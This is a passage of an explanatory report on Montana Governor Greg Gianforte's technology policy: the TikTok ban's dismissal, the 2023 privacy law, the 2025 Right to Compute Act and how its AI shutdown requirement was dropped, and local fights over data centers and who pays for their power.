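The deal triggered a clause in SB 419 that voided the ban if TikTok was sold. On February 20, 2026, the two sides filed an agreement to end the lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Drops Montana-Ban Challenge After Joint-Venture Formation* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization that had supported TikTok, lists the appeal as dismissed as moot on September 1, 2026, on its case page, *Alario v. Knudsen*. Montana never enforced the ban, and the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Molloy's ruling was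 correct.

### The consumer privacy law

Two days after signing the TikTok ban, Gianforte signed the privacy law that Molloy would later cite against it. Republican Senator Daniel Zolnikov sponsored the law, Senate Bill 384, the Consumer Data Privacy Act. It passed unanimously, so a veto would have had little chance of surviving an override.

The act gave Montanans the right to find out whether a company was processing their personal data, and to refuse its sale or its use for targeted advertising and some kinds of profiling. They could refuse through an "opt-out preference signal", which a browser sends to each website, instead of asking each company separately. Companies had to secure the data they held, collect no more than they needed and assess the risks of certain uses. The act took effect on October 1, 2024, and the attorney general enforces it.

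As passed, Montana's consumer privacy law covered companies that handled the data of at least 50,000 Montanans, not counting data used only to complete payments. The threshold was 25,000 for companies that made more than a quarter of their revenue from selling data, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *Montana Passes 9th Comprehensive Consumer Privacy Law in the U.S* (2023).

Byte Back's *Montana Legislature Passes Consumer Data Privacy Bill* (2023) ranked the bill among the strongest state privacy bills and noted that other states normally set the main threshold at 100,000 people. Montana's lower threshold was less strict than it looks because it equalled almost 5% of the state's population, while 100,000 people are under 3% of the population of Connecticut, whose law Montana largely copied.

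Two other laws from the 2023 session, both proposed by legislators, dealt with more sensitive data. One required genetic testing companies to get people's consent before using or sharing their genetic data, and the other restricted government use of facial recognition.

### Mining, data centers and broadband

Zolnikov also sponsored Senate Bill 178, which Gianforte signed in 2023. It protected digital-asset mining, in which people run computers to process cryptocurrency transactions and earn new coins. The law stopped utilities from charging miners discriminatory electricity rates and limited local governments' power to restrict mining. It was a narrower precursor to the Right to Compute Act, which Zolnikov sponsored two years later.

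Gianforte had promoted large-scale computing before that. In June 2022 he appeared with the investor Kevin O'Leary at an economic summit in Bozeman to celebrate plans for a 50-megawatt data center in Polson, in northwestern Montana. At full load it would draw about as much electricity as 40,000 average American homes. The company Bitzero and the Confederated Salish and Kootenai Tribes were partners in the announcement, and a nearby hydroelectric dam was to supply the power.

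O'Leary praised Montana for having leaders who had run businesses. But *Gov. Gianforte Celebrates Announcement of New Investment in Data Center, Montana Jobs* (Montana Governor's Office, 2022) gave no cost, number of jobs or opening date. It is evidence of the kind of investment Gianforte wanted, but it doesn't show that the project was completed.

Gianforte relied on public money for broadband more than his speeches in Congress might suggest. In 2021 he signed a law setting up a state grant program for internet providers, and in 2023 the federal government allotted Montana about $629 million to extend service.

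### Re-election in 2024

Gianforte won the 2024 Republican primary with 75% of the vote against Tanner Smith, a state representative. In November he beat the Democrat Ryan Busse, a former sales executive at a gun manufacturer, by 354,569 votes (58.86%) to 232,644 (38.62%). His margin was 20 points, up from 13 in 2020.

Technology policy probably had little to do with the election result. Forecasters had rated the seat as likely or safely Republican, and by election day the courts had kept the TikTok ban from taking effect for ten months. Gianforte lost Gallatin County again, but by about three points instead of eight.

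## Artificial intelligence and data centers, 2025–2026

Gianforte began his second term in January 2025. Montana legislators introduced 48 AI-related bills in that year's session, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). On April 16, Gianforte signed one of them, Senate Bill 212, the Right to Compute Act, making Montana the first state to enact such a law.

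### The right to compute

The sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, was also behind the 2023 laws on consumer privacy and digital-asset mining. He told Murphy (2025) that the right to compute was "basically the right to use technology", and compared today's computers to vehicles and the printing press. In the Daily Montanan's *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana*, he said he wanted to "open the door and then start restricting in a narrow, detailed way", and that other states were trying to ban everything. His claim about other states was an exaggeration, as MultiState was reporting at about the same time that the push for state AI regulation had slowed.

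The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) declares that the state constitution's rights to property and free expression include a fundamental right to own and use computational resources. State and local governments may restrict private ownership or lawful use of those resources only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This test, known as strict scrutiny, is harder to meet than the one the TikTok ban had failed in federal court. It is also far harder to meet than the usual test for zoning, which a rule normally passes if it is reasonably connected to public health, safety or welfare.

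A compelling interest must be "of the highest order", and there must be no less restrictive way to achieve it. The Act lists four examples, and courts may accept others:

- making sure that critical infrastructure under AI control has a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
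- preventing or ending common law nuisances from data centers, such as unreasonable noise

The definition of computational resources is broad enough to include an abacus if read literally, because it covers any tool, digital or analog, that helps people process, store or send information.

The strength of the protection is less certain. The main clause applies to restrictions that infringe "citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A company could argue that any limit on its computers infringes those rights, while a county could answer that the company must prove the infringement first. The Act is also an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can pass a law that conflicts with it. Judges don't have to accept legislators' reading of the constitution. The Act constrains cities and counties most, because they can't override it with their own laws.

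The Senate passed the bill 50–0. The House passed it 61–38 with only three Democrats in favor, although all eight Democrats on the House committee had supported it a week earlier, according to *2025 Capitol Tracker* (Olness and Dietrich, 2025). With the same House vote, an override would have failed by five votes, so Gianforte was freer to veto this bill than the privacy law, which had passed unanimously.

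### How the shutdown requirement disappeared

Zolnikov's original bill would have required operators of critical infrastructure, such as dams, electric substations, wastewater plants and oil refineries, to be able to take control back from an AI system. The table compares the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as Zolnikov introduced it, with the Act that Gianforte signed.

| | Introduced in January 2025 | Signed in April 2025 |
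|---|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Any that control a critical facility, wholly or partly | Only those that make, or are a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision" |
| Main duty | Be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time | Write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system |
| Continuing duties | Review and test the policy every year, including a fallback for running without the AI | None |
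| Federal plans | No provision | A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough |

The Senate Energy, Technology and Federal Relations Committee made the change on February 25, 2025, before the bill reached the Senate floor. The Montana Legislature's copy of the amendment lists Zolnikov as the requester but includes no reason for the request.

The enrolled bill, the final version sent to Gianforte, still shows "shutdown capabilities" struck out of its title. Some later descriptions missed the change. *Montana lawmakers consider regulations for artificial intelligence* (Desroches, 2025) still described a return to human control in late March. The Montana Department of Labor and Industry's slides, *AI Legislative Update*, put the old requirement in the heading and the new one underneath.

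The duty that remains is weak. An operator's policy doesn't have to include a shutdown plan. The operator has no deadline for writing the policy and doesn't have to show it to anyone. The Act sets no penalty and assigns no official to enforce it, though someone hurt in an accident might use a missing policy as evidence of negligence.

The Act's drafting adds to the problem. Operators must consider recognized guidance, including "ISO/IEC 4200", probably an error for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The Act also never defines "consequential decision", which in Colorado's 2024 AI law means a decision about people's jobs, loans, housing or similar matters. If a Montana court adopted that meaning, software that opened the gates of a dam might not count as "critical".

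Two smaller edits loosened the limits on governments. The first version limited compelling interests to those "in public health or safety", and the final version dropped that restriction. Legislators also removed the word "fee" from the list of government actions that the Act covers. As a result, a Montana government can probably charge data centers for the costs they cause more easily than it can keep them out.

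### A county's pause under the Act

On July 9, 2026, Missoula County's commissioners voted unanimously to stop construction or expansion of data centers for up to a year while planners rewrote the rules. An Idaho company, Krambu, had applied to put an AI data center using up to 29 megawatts in an old mill at Bonner. The mill's owner withdrew his support that week (Drew, 2026, *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation*), but the commissioners went ahead with the pause.

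The pause almost certainly counts as a government action under the Act, which covers county ordinances. A data center is computing infrastructure, and running one is lawful. The county could still argue that it was regulating land use, as counties have long done, and had not infringed anyone's fundamental rights. If a judge agreed, that might end the case.

Otherwise the county would need a compelling interest. Noise is its best one, because the Act expressly allows action to prevent nuisances from data centers. A cryptocurrency mine ran at the same mill from 2017 to 2020, and its noise and energy use led to the county's current rules, according to Fairbanks in *Missoula County Adopts Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers*. Heavy demand for power is a serious planning problem, but it is not obviously a nuisance. The planning director, Karen Hughes, said that backup generation for a 37-megawatt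 data center would be equivalent to supplying all of Missoula's households.

The county would also have to show that the pause was demonstrably necessary. Hughes said that the existing rules, written in 2021, did not adequately address water, heat, air quality or constant low-frequency noise. But the county based its emergency on "potential impacts", and it had 30 days after the vote to begin a study verifying that the emergency existed. A challenger would say that the county acted before it had proof.

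Narrow tailoring would probably be the hardest requirement to meet. The pause is short, and the county can extend it only once, for another year. John Hart, a county attorney, said that the county had no power to ban data centers permanently. But the pause applies to data centers of every size, when the county could have limited noise or paused only the largest projects. A pause limited to large, noisy sites would probably survive a legal challenge more easily.

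### The first arguments over the Act

The city of Missoula, which has its own zoning, went further than the county. City staff said in July that the new zoning code allowed data centers only in heavy industrial districts and that the city had none. In October the city council broadened its definition of a data center to close what staff called a "loophole" (Weiss, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*).

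CubCloud AI, a company founded in Missoula, sued the city on November 4, 2026, arguing that the change prevented it from expanding and violated the Right to Compute Act. The Goldwater Institute, a conservative legal and policy group in Arizona, represents the company. Its lawyer Dave Roland said the city had targeted data centers because it "considers them the wrong type of business" (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). He accepted that a city could protect people from excessive noise, light or pollution, but said the rules must be narrowly tailored to do so.

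The city's restriction has no end date, so it looks harder to defend than the county's pause. The city's best answer may be that a company can ask to have its land rezoned. But the planning commission and the council would decide that request, and the council has just shown that it doesn't want data centers.

Critics of the Act say that it discourages local governments from regulating at all. *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026) quotes Mark Morse, who chairs the Yellowstone County Commission, about a proposed data center on 5,000 acres near Broadview: "We don't know what we have the power to do." His uncertainty is understandable because the courts have provided little guidance. Missoula County acted despite the Act, so counties still have some power to regulate, but using it is now riskier, and a small county may not want to pay for a lawsuit.

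### Other AI laws of 2025

Gianforte also signed House Bill 178, from Republican Representative Braxton Mitchell, which barred state and local agencies from some uses of AI and required them to disclose others. The version before the legislature prohibited agencies from using AI to manipulate people's behavior, to classify people in ways that led to unlawful discrimination, or to watch public spaces, with some exceptions. It also required a human to review any AI recommendation that could affect a person's rights. Mitchell gave the example of a system that found somebody ineligible for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes (Sagner, 2025, *Montana Lawmakers Move to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*).

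House Bill 178 fits well with the Right to Compute Act because both restrain government. The new deepfake rules restrain private people, but for a purpose the Act lists as compelling. The session's deepfake bills dealt with unlabeled deepfakes in the 60 days before an election, sexually explicit fakes, and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness without consent.

Legislators were less willing to regulate how companies use AI. Democratic Representative Jill Cohenour proposed a bill to let regulators inspect health insurers' AI software and to limit the software's role in decisions about care. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Montana opposed the bill and said that it used automation only to approve requests. A House committee shelved the bill, so it never reached Gianforte.

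### The governors' letter to Congress

In June 2025, two months after signing the Act, Gianforte joined 16 other Republican governors in asking Congress to drop the AI moratorium from President Trump's tax and spending bill. The House version would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI regulations for ten years. The governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wanted states to keep the power to protect their residents. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was so broad that it is hard to say how much the letter mattered.

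Gianforte accepted limits on AI regulation in April but defended states' power to regulate AI in June. The positions are compatible if the question is who should set the limits. Montana's legislature set the limits in the Right to Compute Act and can change them or add exceptions, whereas under the moratorium, Congress would have set the limits for every state.

The House version of the moratorium exempted state laws whose main purpose was to remove obstacles to AI, so the core of the Right to Compute Act would probably have survived. Montana's critical infrastructure requirement and its labeling rule for election deepfakes would have been at greater risk. Still, someone who saw state regulation as the main threat to AI would have had good reason to welcome the moratorium. Gianforte's signature on the letter suggests he cared more about state authority, at least in this case.

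In November 2025 the Republican Governors Association chose Gianforte as its chair for 2026. The next month Trump directed the Justice Department, by executive order, to challenge state AI laws in court. The Right to Compute Act is an unlikely target because it mostly restrains regulators and expressly does not affect federal law.

### Data centers and who pays for their power

Gianforte had promoted data centers since the Polson announcement of 2022. The 2025 legislature helped by lowering their property-tax rate, and its *HB 424* gave developers more time to build and still qualify for the special tax class for data centers.

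In October 2025 Gianforte led a trade mission to South Korea and Japan. The next month his office announced a memorandum with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, a Japanese engineering company, about possible data centers and power infrastructure in southern Montana. He said Montana had "affordable, reliable energy, a skilled workforce, and a welcoming environment for innovation". The two sides agreed only to explore whether projects were feasible.

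A few days earlier, nine organizations had asked the Public Service Commission, which regulates Montana's utilities, to make data centers pay for the power generation they need. NorthWestern Energy, the state's largest utility, had signed letters of intent to supply three data centers with up to 1,400 megawatts, according to Lundquist's *Gianforte promotes Montana for data-center development*. That was twice the load of all its existing Montana customers and 28 times the size of the Polson project. NorthWestern had not said how serving the data centers would affect other customers' bills.

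One of the nine groups, the Montana Environmental Information Center, also disputed the promise of jobs. Its representative, Shannon James, pointed to a $1 billion Apple data center in North Carolina that created fewer than 100 permanent jobs. One site can't show what would happen in Montana, and the figure excludes construction work, but the example is a reasonable caution against judging a data center's value by the size of the investment.

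On March 31, 2026, NorthWestern proposed special terms for new or expanding customers that would use at least five megawatts. These customers would have to commit to a minimum contract, put up collateral and pay a charge if they left early.

Suppose NorthWestern spends $100 million on equipment for a data center and expects to recover $5 million a year for 20 years, ignoring interest. If the data center closes after six years, NorthWestern will still have $70 million to recover. Without special terms, it might try to recover that money from its other customers. A termination charge makes the departing company pay, and collateral protects the other customers if that company has gone bankrupt.

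On June 18, 2026, Gianforte announced that the state's Department of Environmental Quality would ask to take part in the case. He said that Montana was "open for business" but that large new users must "pay their own way" (Montana Governor's Office, *Gov. Gianforte, DEQ Intervene in Large New Load Tariff Case*, 2026). This was close to what the nine organizations had asked for the previous autumn, though they still disagreed with him about whether Montana should be recruiting data centers.

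Gianforte then signed Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, as his office announced on July 8. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle were among the companies that had joined in March, promising to build, bring or buy new power for their data centers, to pay for upgrades to the grid, and to pay for the power whether or not they used it. Gianforte said companies would cover the full cost "no matter what", according to the Montana Governor's Office's *Gov. Gianforte Signs Ratepayer Protection Pledge to Protect Montana Consumers* (2026). For Montana customers, NorthWestern's terms matter more than the pledge, because the commission can make those terms binding and they would also apply to companies that never signed the pledge.

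Gianforte wanted more energy production as well. He asked his Unleashing American-made Energy Task Force for ways to keep electricity delivery stable, speed up permits, and end what his office called "frivolous litigation" against energy projects. His office cited a forecast that electricity demand across the West would grow by 20% in ten years, up from the 9% the same forecasters had expected three years earlier.

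In these announcements, Gianforte treated AI as both a source of investment and jobs and a possible burden on household bills. They do not show what he thinks about catastrophic risks, such as people losing control of advanced AI.

### Opposition in Yellowstone and Butte

Some people objected to the data centers themselves, so protecting customers from higher bills did not satisfy them. Quantica Infrastructure announced its plan for the 5,000 acres near Broadview in August 2025, and residents went to Yellowstone County's meetings to complain about water and energy prices. More than 7,000 people signed a petition to require approval from two-thirds of the county's voters before anyone could build or expand a data center.

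In July 2026 the county commissioners voted to ask a court whether that petition was legal. Their lawyers were mainly concerned about *Treasure County v. Edlund*, a Montana Supreme Court decision that had struck down a citizens' initiative to regulate wind farms because it exceeded the county's zoning powers. The petition might therefore have failed even without the Right to Compute Act. *Yellowstone County sues over initiative aimed at Quantica data center* (Tollefson, 2026) reports that in October the county sued over a new initiative, which would force it to disclose its employees' communications with the data center industry.

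Butte-Silver Bow, a combined city and county, had a similar dispute. A group called 406 People First wanted voters to approve any new data center, and the local government tried to change the group's deadline for collecting signatures after the fact. In August a judge temporarily blocked the change (Drew, 2026, *Citizens group gets temporary reprieve in Butte-Silver Bow data center lawsuit*). By early September the commissioners had voted to pursue a temporary pause on data centers (Thompson, 2026, *Butte-Silver Bow County commission votes to pursue temporary moratorium on data centers*).

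In late October Montana joined a federal program that speeds up permits for qualifying projects. KTVQ's *Montana joins federal fast-track permitting program* (2026) suggested that the Broadview data center could benefit. The legislature could change the rules again in its next regular session, in early 2027. Josh Slotnick, a Missoula County commissioner, expected AI companies to lobby legislators. He warned supporters of the county's pause that the legislature had "a proud tradition of undoing what Missoula County has done".
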